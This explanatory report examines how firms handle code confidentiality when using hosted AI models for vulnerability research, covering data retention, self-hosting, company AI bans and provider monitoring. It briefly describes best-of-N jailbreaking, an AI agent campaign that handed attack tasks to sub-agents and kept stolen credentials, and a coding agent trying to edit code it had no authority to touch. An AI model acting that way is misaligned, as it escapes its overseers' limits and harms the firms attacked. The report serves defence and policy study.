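# Confidential code and access to AI for cyber defence

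## Why AI security work requires handing over code

Large language models can find flaws in software, confirm them and draft repairs. The most capable models run on computers that belong to their makers or to cloud companies, so a defender who wants to use them has to send source code, crash reports or records of an attack to another firm. Trade secrecy, data-protection law and export rules often forbid this, while attackers ignore such restrictions. It is unclear whether defenders will rely instead on models that anyone can download, whether attackers will benefit more from AI, or whether the makers will find ways to offer their best models without requiring defenders to hand over confidential material.

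A *hosted model* runs on servers belonging to its maker or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. *Self-hosting* means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that prompts (the text a user sends to the model) stay within the user's own systems.

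### How a model searches software for flaws

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, divides the work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it (usually with an input that triggers it), patching it, and checking the patch. *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026), by Yan, who works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, follows one small flaw through all four. In the example, a web service takes an order number and returns the order. A few lines of Python paste whatever the customer typed into a database command written in the query language SQL. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number changes the command and may get back other people's orders.

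To notice this, the model has to follow data from where it enters the program (the source) to where it can do harm (the sink). Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* treats tracking data between the two, across functions and files, as a central test of a model's skill. Both lie within five lines in Yan's example, but in a real product they may be in distant files, with checks in between that may or may not stop the dangerous input. A firm therefore cannot avoid the confidentiality problem by sending a few harmless-looking lines, because whether the flaw exists may depend on the lines it holds back.

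After proposing a flaw, the model tests it. In Yan's account, a second agent (a model that acts in steps and uses tools) starts with a fresh copy of the service and only the location of the suspected flaw. It sends a request and gets customer data back. The repair passes the order number to the database separately from the command, so the database can never read it as an instruction. The agents then replay the attack, run the existing tests and attack the repaired code again. Finally, a person approves the change.

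Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe much the same loop on a larger scale. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug, and a separate agent then examined each file. Each agent read the code, guessed where a bug might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported a bug with a working proof or stated that it had found nothing. Isolating the container keeps the experiment from harming other systems, but it doesn't keep the code secret, because whatever the model reads must still reach the computer on which the model runs.

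By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents had discovered, validated and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. Of these tasks, only patching is mainly defensive; the others are also useful to attackers. But the defender also has the code itself. In the first ten months of 2026, vulnerability records that vendors and projects published for their own software rose 2.8-fold from a year earlier, while those from third parties such as outside researchers rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. The inference is tentative because few records name the tool that found the flaw. If it is right, a rule that keeps owners from showing their code to a good model removes the advantage that put them ahead.

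### What the text gives away

Source code is often a trade secret. US and EU law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a firm that discloses its code carelessly can lose its legal claim as well as its lead over competitors.

Code also contains passwords and access keys that programmers wrote into it for convenience. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that internal code collections are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain such secrets, and that about 28% of incidents originate outside code, in places such as the chat service Slack and the ticket system Jira. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but a higher rate in internal code is plausible because people are less careful where they think nobody is looking.

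Many crash reports include a copy of part of a program's memory at the moment it failed, which may contain a customer's record or an encryption key. Incident logs list account names, internal addresses and the commands an intruder ran, and sometimes the data the intruder took. A model also works better with information that isn't in the code. Yan advises teams to give it design documents, past patches, and interviews with the engineers who know which controls protect which service. A firm that follows this advice also discloses how its services are defended.

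The model's answer is also sensitive, because a list of confirmed flaws with a working attack for each is more useful to a thief than the code itself, at least until the flaws are fixed.

### Where the model runs and who can read the text

Encryption protects code on its way to a model, but an ordinary model service has to decrypt the code to process it. Who can read the code at that point depends on who controls the machine running the model and what that machine stores.

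When a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider's systems process the text, and the provider decides which employees may see it. Any stored copy could be stolen or obtained by court order. Most providers also carry out *misuse monitoring*, the automated or human review of traffic for signs of attacks and other abuse. *Zero data retention* (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request, with exceptions that vary by provider. Google Cloud advises firms to insist on strict ZDR agreements so that neither their code nor the flaws found in it are used to train outside models. The provider's machines still process the text under ZDR, and ZDR can conflict with misuse monitoring, which sometimes requires stored records. Anthropic uses the term *covered model* for a model capable enough to be subject to extra rules on retention and access.

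Many firms use the same models through their own account with a cloud company. The customer then usually controls who in the firm may use the model and where the data is stored, but the cloud company still operates the hardware, and the contract determines whether the model's maker can see any of the data. Two arrangements try to limit outside access further. With *customer-held logs*, the records for misuse monitoring are kept in storage controlled by the customer rather than the provider. *Confidential computing* processes data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read, though the customer has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

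A self-hosted model keeps a firm's text from outside readers, though the firm's own administrators can still see it. The firm also has to run the model, and Edera's *Beyond the Safeguards* notes that it then pays for infrastructure instead of for each piece of text processed. A firm can restrict access further with an *air-gapped system*, a computer system with no connection to outside networks. Only people with access to the facility can read what is on it. Self-hosting today mostly means using open-weight models, but an air-gapped system can also run a closed model if its maker agrees to install it inside the customer's facility.

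A firm can also split the work between hosted and local models. Nohl reports in *Beyond Fable* that many clients of security testers, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure, do not want their source code on cloud services, and argues that a contract with the provider cannot fully remove the risk. As an alternative, Nohl's team had a hosted model write instructions using only the list of files, the database layout, the web routes and the outside components in use. A small open-weight model on a laptop followed the instructions and read the code, and a hosted model then merged the results into a report. Nohl notes that this keeps the source code in-house but still discloses internal names and architecture. The last step is a greater concern, because it sends the hosted model a list of the vulnerabilities found in the code.

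### Four limits on the defender

Three kinds of rule can stop a defender from sending text to a hosted model. The first is the owner's confidentiality requirement, which may come from company policy or from a contract with a customer or supplier. The owner can relax its policy whenever it judges the risk worth taking, but changing a contract requires the other party's consent.

Regulated data, such as health records, bank details and other personal data, carries legal duties that the firm cannot waive. This data turns up in logs and crash reports even when the code itself is not sensitive.

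Export rules cover *controlled technical data*, meaning information about military or dual-use items, sometimes including source code, that can't be released to foreigners without permission. The law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a *deemed export*. For a hosted model, the nationality of the provider's staff therefore matters legally, as does the location of its servers.

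People often confuse these limits with a fourth, the provider's choice of whom to serve and what to refuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with a second access programme into three tiers. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to vetted defenders. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) calls this policy practical but hard on independent open-source maintainers, who lack corporate defence budgets.

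Defenders who have access to a hosted model can still have their requests refused. A *safeguard refusal* is a hosted model's rejection of a request because it resembles an attack, as much legitimate security work does. When Anthropic added cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 and said it might block suspicious traffic, it acknowledged, in a statement that SC Media quoted, that this "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

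Restricted access to models and the need to keep code confidential are separate problems with different remedies. An open-source maintainer has no secret to protect but lacks access. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) addresses that with free scans by the company's strongest models. A bank may pass every vetting procedure and still be unable to send its code, in which case it needs better privacy rather than better vetting. Self-hosting an open-weight model avoids the provider's restrictions and usually solves the confidentiality problem too, which is perhaps why the two problems look alike. The provider's control over access also affects confidentiality, since a company that wants to catch misuse has a reason to read, and sometimes keep, what its customers send.

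### An invented firm with 100 flaws

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the quantities relate. A firm's code contains 100 flaws, spread evenly. The firm is allowed to send 40% of the code to a hosted model that finds 60% of the flaws in the code it reads, so the model finds 24 and leaves 76. If the firm also runs a weaker self-hosted model that finds 35% of the flaws in the withheld code, that model finds another 21, leaving 55. If the hosted model had scanned all the code, 40 would have remained. In each case, an attacker then finds a fifth of the remaining flaws.

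| What the firm scans | Found and fixed | Left | Attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% it may share, with the hosted model | 24 | 76 | about 15 |
| The same, plus the rest with a self-hosted model | 45 | 55 | 11 |
| Everything, with the hosted model | 60 | 40 | 8 |

Let *s* be the share of code the firm may send out, and *h* and *o* the fractions of flaws that the hosted model and the firm's own model find. The number of flaws left is 100 × (1 − *sh* − (1 − *s*)*o*). Secrecy leaves 100 × (1 − *s*)(*h* − *o*) more flaws than free use of the hosted model would, here 15. Without the firm's own model as a fallback, the difference would be 36. With a fallback, the difference depends on how much code the firm withholds and on the gap between the two models, so it doesn't change if both models improve by the same number of percentage points.

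The table optimistically treats every flaw found as fixed. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source projects, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, although three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. The table also doesn't show how many flaws an attacker needs. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of finding each of 40 flaws, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 7,500. In this example, better scanning reduces the number of ways in but never comes close to keeping the attacker out.

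The last column also assumes that finds are independent, so a flaw the defender's model missed is no harder for the attacker to find than any other. If everyone instead finds flaws in strict order of difficulty, a searcher who finds 20% finds the easiest 20%. The attacker then finds nothing in code that the defender has scanned with a stronger model. The three results become 12, 0 and 0, with all 12 in code that nobody scanned, and the modest self-hosted model protects as well as the hosted one. If the attacker's model finds the easiest half, the results are 30, 9 and 0, where the 9 are flaws too hard for the firm's own model but not for the attacker's. When flaws are found in strict order, the defender's permitted model must therefore be at least as good as the attacker's to leave the attacker nothing to find.

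The security vendor Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they found 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Chance would produce nearly the same counts (104, 21 and 1) if the projects held 300 issues and each model independently found a sixth of them. However, some of the 121 may not be real flaws, and since different models are unlikely to make the same mistake, these false findings would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

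*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 known flaws. All ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If the models' successes had been statistically independent, their measured success rates would predict fewer than one flaw in each group. Most of the flaws that every model found were in web languages, while most of those that every model missed were in C, an older language used in much infrastructure software. The test is biased towards overlap in what the models find, because an AI system had already found every flaw and the models were told which files to read.

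Repeated runs of one model show a similar split. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran identical scans five times in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. When Claude reported a flaw that Snyk's conventional scanner also lists, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases), but half of the models' additional findings appeared in only one run.

Every day, open-source maintainers see different people find the same bugs. The Linux kernel's security guide, as quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, describes AI-found bugs as surfacing with several researchers at once, "often on the same day". In October 2026, Lbath and colleagues note, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. An older estimate was that only about 5.7% of privately held flaws are rediscovered each year. Such collisions should be rarer in a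 firm's private code than in Linux or PHP, because few outsiders ever read it. A scan of withheld code with a modest self-hosted model probably removes many of the easy flaws that a weak attacker would find. Finding the harder flaws seems to depend more on chance, so a second model or a repeated scan may help the firm as much as a better model would.

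## Company rules on putting source code into AI tools, from Samsung's ban onward

How much code a firm withholds from hosted models depends first on its own rules. The best-known example is Samsung Electronics, where semiconductor employees put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within 20 days in early 2023.

### Samsung's ban and its reversal

All three employees were doing ordinary work. According to CIO Dive, one entered faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data about the company's facilities, and asked for a fix. Another wanted ChatGPT to optimise code for spotting defective equipment. The third wanted the minutes of a meeting. Tom's Hardware reports that this employee converted a recording to text with Clova, an app from the Korean company Naver, so the contents of the meeting went to two outside companies.

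Samsung worried that material on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete and might reach other users, according to an internal memo described by The Japan Times (2023). The worry about other users had some basis, because OpenAI could at the time train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, and a model can sometimes repeat text from its training. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, reported that it was unclear whether any other user had seen the leaked material.

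After the leaks, Samsung limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or about 25 lines of code at 40 characters a line. A programmer can still ask about a single function within that limit, but can't request a security review that spans several files. The chip division also told its staff to stop using generative AI for work. From 1 May, Samsung temporarily banned the tools on company computers in its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and appliances and had no part in the three leaks. It also asked staff not to upload anything about the company from their own devices. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) quotes a Samsung memo warning that employees could be fired for violations.

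Other companies had similar rules. Jo lists the Korean firms SK hynix and Posco and several large American banks, and Fortune (2023) reported restrictions at Apple. In 2023, Goldman Sachs barred its employees from using ChatGPT, but its developers still used other generative AI tools to write and test code.

Samsung had called its restrictions temporary, but they lasted for years. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that the DX division would allow all three services from 12 June 2026, alongside Gauss, the in-house system that Samsung had encouraged staff to use instead. The company chose them after a pilot with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) then announced access for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and all DX staff worldwide.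 Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the announcement lists among its uses reviewing code and debugging, the task the first of the three employees had wanted help with in 2023.

Reports conflict on whether Samsung's chip division had started using outside AI services. Nam wrote that the division had not yet set a date for them, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that it already used Claude and opened ChatGPT on 12 June as well. TechBriefly's account fits better with TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, which relays a Korean report that the chip unit System LSI gave its software developers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in May.

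Under the new rules, Samsung's code still goes to an outside company, but through a different account. In 2023 OpenAI said it would exclude business customers' conversations from training by default, which largely addresses the fear that code could reach other users. How far the concern about outside storage still applies depends on the provider's retention terms. Samsung said it reversed the ban because it needed speed and a choice of tools, so it may have decided that going without AI tools was worse than the risk of using them.

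### How many firms still ban the tools

Samsung's path seems to have been common. Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024) reports that 27% of organisations had banned generative AI at least temporarily. Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026) puts bans and rigid limits on what staff may enter at 7%, down from 28% a year earlier. The study surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals in 12 countries in September 2025. All had some responsibility for data privacy, so they ought to know their employers' rules.

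Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, paid for the survey. It nearly doubled the sample between the two years, but a drop of 21 points is too large to come from that alone. A bigger problem is that Cisco counts bans and data limits together, so it isn't clear how many of the 7% forbid the tools altogether.

A company that blocks some AI applications may still pay for others, such as Claude. In the security vendor Netskope's annual report on 2025, 90% of organisations blocked at least one AI application, and the average organisation actively blocked ten. The most commonly blocked were ZeroGPT, which checks whether a text is machine-written (45% of organisations), and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (43%). In Netskope's July 2026 report, 75% of organisations used Claude Code and 58% used Codex. Fewer than 1% had used either a year before.

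Netskope takes these numbers from the traffic of some of its own customers, who probably care more about data leaks than most firms because they pay for software that inspects what their staff send out. The traffic also doesn't show whether a developer had approval to use a tool, since Claude Code traffic looks much the same either way. Still, three quarters of these firms had a coding agent on their networks, and it is unlikely that most of them forbade it. The usual rule by 2026 appears to be a list of approved tools, with limits on what each may receive.

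### What staff send anyway

The broadest evidence on rule-breaking comes from Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Almost half of employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, and 57% said they hid their use of AI. The school's researchers worked with the consultancy KPMG and surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. Melbourne Business School says more than 32,000 of them were workers.

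People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true share may be higher. But "sensitive company information" covers far more than source code. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of those who admitted a breach may have been thinking of a general confidentiality rule.

Network measurements avoid the problem of self-reporting but cover narrower groups. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 data breach study by Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, found that 67% of AI users on corporate devices reached the tools through non-corporate accounts. Source code was the type of data they most often submitted to outside models. Netskope's July figures are lower, with 30% of AI users on personal applications only and another 14% switching between personal and company ones, as one would expect because Netskope's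 customers pay to control this behaviour. Even among these customers, the move to company accounts stopped around March 2026 and has since slightly reversed.

Netskope also counts policy violations, meaning attempts by a person or an agent to send an AI service something the organisation's rules forbid. Source code made up 42% of these violations in 2025 and, according to IT Brief Australia, 35% in the July 2026 data, level with regulated data. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* puts source code's share at 15% in Europe, but that count also covers personal cloud storage and other applications, and regulated data dominates it.

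These shares depend on firms' rules as well as on what their staff do. A firm with no rule about source code records no source-code violations, however much code its staff put into AI tools, and half of the organisations in Netskope's annual report had no enforceable data rules for AI applications. When a firm approves Claude Code for its own repositories, using it there stops being a violation. The fall from 42% to 35% could therefore mean that staff became more careful, or only that more firms approved such tools.

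The totals are ambiguous too. Over a year, weekly violations at the average organisation rose from 44 to 69, while prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731, so the rate fell from about 29 violations per thousand prompts to 15. But coding agents send many prompts to complete one task, which would lower the rate even if nobody's habits had changed.

Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne survey, told HR Grapevine (2025) that "if employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing." The trade press article *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans* cites a Gartner survey with a similar finding. Of the 302 security leaders surveyed, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited public AI tools. The figure doesn't separate suspicion from evidence.

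Secret use of banned AI tools is close to the worst outcome for security. A programmer who pastes a troublesome function into a personal account gets that function repaired, but nobody scans the rest of the product, and the firm doesn't know what it has disclosed. When staff ignore a ban, the firm therefore loses some secrecy and gets almost none of the defensive benefit of AI.

### Sorting code into classes

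Netskope advises firms to draw up a matrix of applications and approved uses, with particular attention to source code, regulated data and intellectual property. One service might be approved for programming only, and another for sensitive documents but not for code. Applied to source code, such a matrix could look like this invented one:

| Class of code | Example | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
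| Public | Open-source components, published samples | Any approved tool |
| Internal | Staff scheduling, ordinary web pages | A hosted model under the company's account |
| Confidential | The core product, login and payment code | A hosted model with ZDR, after sign-off by the code's owner |
| Restricted | A client's code, export-controlled code | A self-hosted model, or none |

Passwords and access keys should never be in a prompt, but they made up 10% of violations in Netskope's July data. A firm can easily remove them before an AI scan because conventional scanners already find them.

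To enforce the matrix, a firm routes AI traffic through a gateway that inspects each request and blocks what the rules forbid. The gateway has to identify the class of each piece of code, but many firms have never labelled their data properly. In Cisco's survey, 66% of organisations had a tagging system, and about half of those, or roughly a third of all organisations, called it comprehensive. The survey covered data in general rather than source code. Firms can label a whole repository at once, but the label is lost when programmers copy code into another repository.

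Confidentiality classes also complicate the search for flaws, because a model may need to trace data through code in different classes. Suppose a public web page passes a customer's input to confidential payment code. To trace that input fully, the firm must treat the whole scan as confidential and use a model approved for the strictest class along the path. The more finely a firm divides its code, the more of these paths cross from one class to another.

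Coding agents add a difficulty that Samsung didn't face in 2023, because they open files on their own instead of working only with what an employee pastes in. The firm can no longer rely on the employee to judge each piece of text, so it has to use file permissions to limit what the agent can open. At Samsung's System LSI division, Claude Code reportedly tried to edit code it had no authority to touch, among other mistakes. Samsung's engineers review everything it produces before it affects existing designs.

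### Code that belongs to someone else

A firm can quickly reclassify its own code, but much of the code in its products may belong to others. A supplier that licenses source code typically limits who may see it, often to the customer's employees and to contractors who accept the same duty of secrecy. Whether a model provider counts as such a contractor depends on the contract's wording, and a contract from before 2023 is unlikely to address this. Code written for a client raises the same question, and the client may own the copyright as well.

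If a contract forbids disclosing code to third parties, sending it to an AI provider may be a breach even if the provider promises not to store it and deletes it immediately. Self-hosting the model usually avoids this problem. But where the supplier delivers only a compiled program, the licence may forbid reverse engineering, and that prohibition applies wherever the model runs.

A hypothetical maker of payment terminals licenses the driver for its card reader and writes the rest of the code itself. It can scan its own code with a hosted model, but the model can't trace the card data once it enters the driver. The firm could ask the supplier for consent to include the driver, which takes time when a device has dozens of suppliers, or it could run a weaker local model on the driver. Asking the supplier to scan the driver is probably best if the supplier is willing, since the supplier may be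 the only one able to ship a fix.

Security testers face this problem in nearly every job, because the code they read belongs to their clients. Nohl describes clients who don't want their source code on cloud services. Those clients can hold a tester to that restriction even if the tester's own policy allows every AI tool.

Only 55% of organisations in Cisco's survey require contracts with AI providers to settle data ownership, usage rights and intellectual property, although 79% say that providers will adjust contracts or settings to limit their own use of data. Firms without such terms may struggle to show that they took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. If a supplier has withheld permission to share its code, a contract with the AI provider doesn't change that.

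### Is the code already in the cloud?

Many firms keep their code with GitHub, which Microsoft owns, or with another cloud host, so they have already accepted the risks of storing it with an outside company. One argument is that refusing to show the same code to a model therefore protects very little.

The argument is strongest when the same company hosts the code and provides the model service. According to Netskope's annual report, a third of organisations used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and 27% used Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several makers. Netskope says Bedrock isolates customers' data, keeps it in the regions they choose, and doesn't share it with third parties or train on it. A firm whose code is already on Amazon's servers adds little risk by having a model read it there.

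Storing code with a second company adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the host has a 1% chance each year of leaking the firm's code, and that an independent model provider which keeps a copy has the same chance. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1.99%, nearly double. The firm's use of a cloud host shows that it tolerates a risk about as large as the provider's. The provider's risk still adds to the total, though zero data retention (ZDR) would reduce it.

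A security scan also gives the model provider the confirmed flaws and any background the security team supplies, which may never have been on the code host. The argument therefore works well for ordinary code on a shared cloud but poorly for the full record of a security investigation.

### Whether the rules stop security work

The claim that company rules block defensive use would have been fair at Samsung in May 2023, because a security team under an outright ban can't use a hosted model without an exception. Few firms now have such a ban, if Cisco's figures are roughly right. Under an approved-tool list, a team can normally ask the approved coding agent to review code it is already allowed to read. That covers a good deal of defensive work and needs no special permission for security.

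It is much harder to find out whether security teams get more or less freedom than other staff, because none of these surveys measures security scanning. Cisco did not ask about it, and Netskope doesn't separate security teams from other users. Some organisations where developers run Claude Code may forbid it on their most sensitive repositories, and the traffic figures would not show this.

There are arguments for and against expecting security staff to get exceptions to these rules. They sit on 42% of the AI governance committees in Cisco's survey, so they often help write the rules and are well placed to ask for an exception. Goldman Sachs had different rules for its developers and its other staff as early as 2023, which shows that firms will make exceptions by job. But security teams also handle the material that policies restrict most, including incident logs and working attacks on the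 firm's own products. I would guess that they more often get access to extra tools than permission to send extra data.

The invented firm with 100 flaws in its code could send out only 40% of that code. Even with a self-hosted model as a fallback, secrecy left it with 15 more flaws than free use of the hosted model would have. If its policy lets 90% go out and the flaws are spread evenly, the difference falls to 2.5. But the withheld tenth may be the code where a good scan matters most. If it contains 30 of the 100 flaws, because it is old or complicated, the difference is 7.5.

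About 41% of organisations in Netskope's July data used Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models locally, so many firms already have the start of an alternative for code they won't send to outside AI services. Netskope attributes the growth of local models to cost as well as control over data, and the figure doesn't measure how many firms use them on that code.

Companies also have to keep their lists of approved models up to date, because approval of one model may not cover its successor. Netskope warns that some models on Bedrock have their own terms and advises firms to review them one by one. A company may therefore allow AI on its code in general but still withhold the strongest model available, as Microsoft reportedly did with Claude Fable 5.

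## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the systems that followed

Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, came with a new rule: from 9 June 2026, Anthropic required a 30-day record of all customer inputs and model responses. The rule applied even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, although customers could buy access to the model through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service.

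OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems that store such records in the customer's own cloud account. This addresses much of the objection to stored data, but the provider's servers still read the code while the model works on it.

### What changed on 9 June

Anthropic already stored conversations from consumers and from companies using Claude's ordinary chat application. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule therefore affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they used Claude directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. These organisations had to turn on retention to use the new models, but they could do so in one workspace, a separate area of the company's account, and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, they needed a separate subscription.

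A firm could thus send ordinary code to Fable 5 and its confidential code to an older Claude model that still came with ZDR. The invented firm with 100 flaws withheld 60% of its code and scanned it with a self-hosted model, which left it with 15 more flaws than if it had used the best model on all its code. If its rules allowed the withheld code to go to a hosted model under ZDR, and the older Claude model found 50% of the flaws where the new one found 60%, the difference would fall to 6. Such a firm could still use AI on its confidential code after the June rule, but it lost the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

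Many businesses nevertheless declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private test questions.

The rule also let some of Anthropic's staff read customers' text. In June, Anthropic wrote that employees could see a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this work with tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of Anthropic's policy, omits the word "serious". It also broadens the exception to deletion after 30 days, from data in a safety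 investigation to data that the automated systems have flagged. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, flagged content can be kept for up to two years. Anthropic's current list of covered models uses the narrower "safety investigation" wording again, so the edits may not reflect a change in practice.

This matters more to security teams than to most customers. A defender's scan resembles an attack, so it is more likely than most requests to be flagged, seen by a human reviewer and kept for more than 30 days. It is also the text a firm would least want stored on someone else's server.

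### The argument for reading many requests together

Anthropic argues for retention on the grounds that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its first example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

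A different example would serve Anthropic's purpose better than this one. Even under its ordinary ZDR terms, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that label text as harmful or harmless. Hundreds of blocked requests from one account would stand out in those results without any stored prompts. Stored text would help only if the classifiers had labelled the failed attempts harmless.

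Anthropic has a stronger argument when a campaign is made up of innocent-looking requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI in which each question looks like ordinary research and only the whole set suggests an attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, and an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. One of those other agents might be asked to try a list of passwords on a server, a request that an authorised tester could also make. The evidence that the passwords were stolen would be in a different session.

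Anthropic adds that thieves sometimes use credentials stolen from honest companies. Detecting them means noticing that an account has stopped behaving normally. The times, volumes and locations of requests are sometimes enough to show this, but if a thief works at the usual hours, probably only the content of the requests would expose the theft.

The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many attacks are missed by single-request checks but visible in the stored text. Anthropic did not give this number in its June policy or in its September announcement of a replacement.

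### Why regulated firms objected

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies generally accepted that data retention had security value, but many found it hard to use a model that required it. A company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts with them. It also has internal requirements for storing and auditing that data.

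Human review was a separate problem because banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules on who may see non-public financial information, privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Those rules may not allow even a careful and discreet Anthropic reviewer to see such material. The firms wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review it.

Stored text can also be stolen or obtained through a court. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never held their data.

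Anthropic stressed that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. That addresses Samsung's 2023 fear that a model might repeat its secrets to other users, but none of the objections above. In an August risk report, which the DeepLearning.AI article quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless its competitors adopted one too.

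### From August to December

OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic, and on 19 August it confirmed that eligible business customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR) with its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) shows that OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that it needed some context over time to detect risks. The two companies disagreed about who should hold the text.

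A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 and announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), which keeps the records in cloud storage under the customer's control. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to respond to customers' objections.

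OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. EFS did not enter public beta until late November, according to Kovacs's (2026) report of 24 November, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Customers could use it directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come.

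The June rule remains the default. Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention on every platform for the six models listed in its *Covered Models* (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Mythos). Eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications while they move to EFS. The offer is temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. It also excludes Mythos, so it doesn't help the approved defenders who use Anthropic's strongest model for security work.

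### How each system handles a request

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks a hosted model to check a payment module for flaws. The model reads the code and answers, and automated checks examine that exchange in isolation. These steps are the same under PSP, EFS and ordinary ZDR, but the three differ in what they record afterwards.

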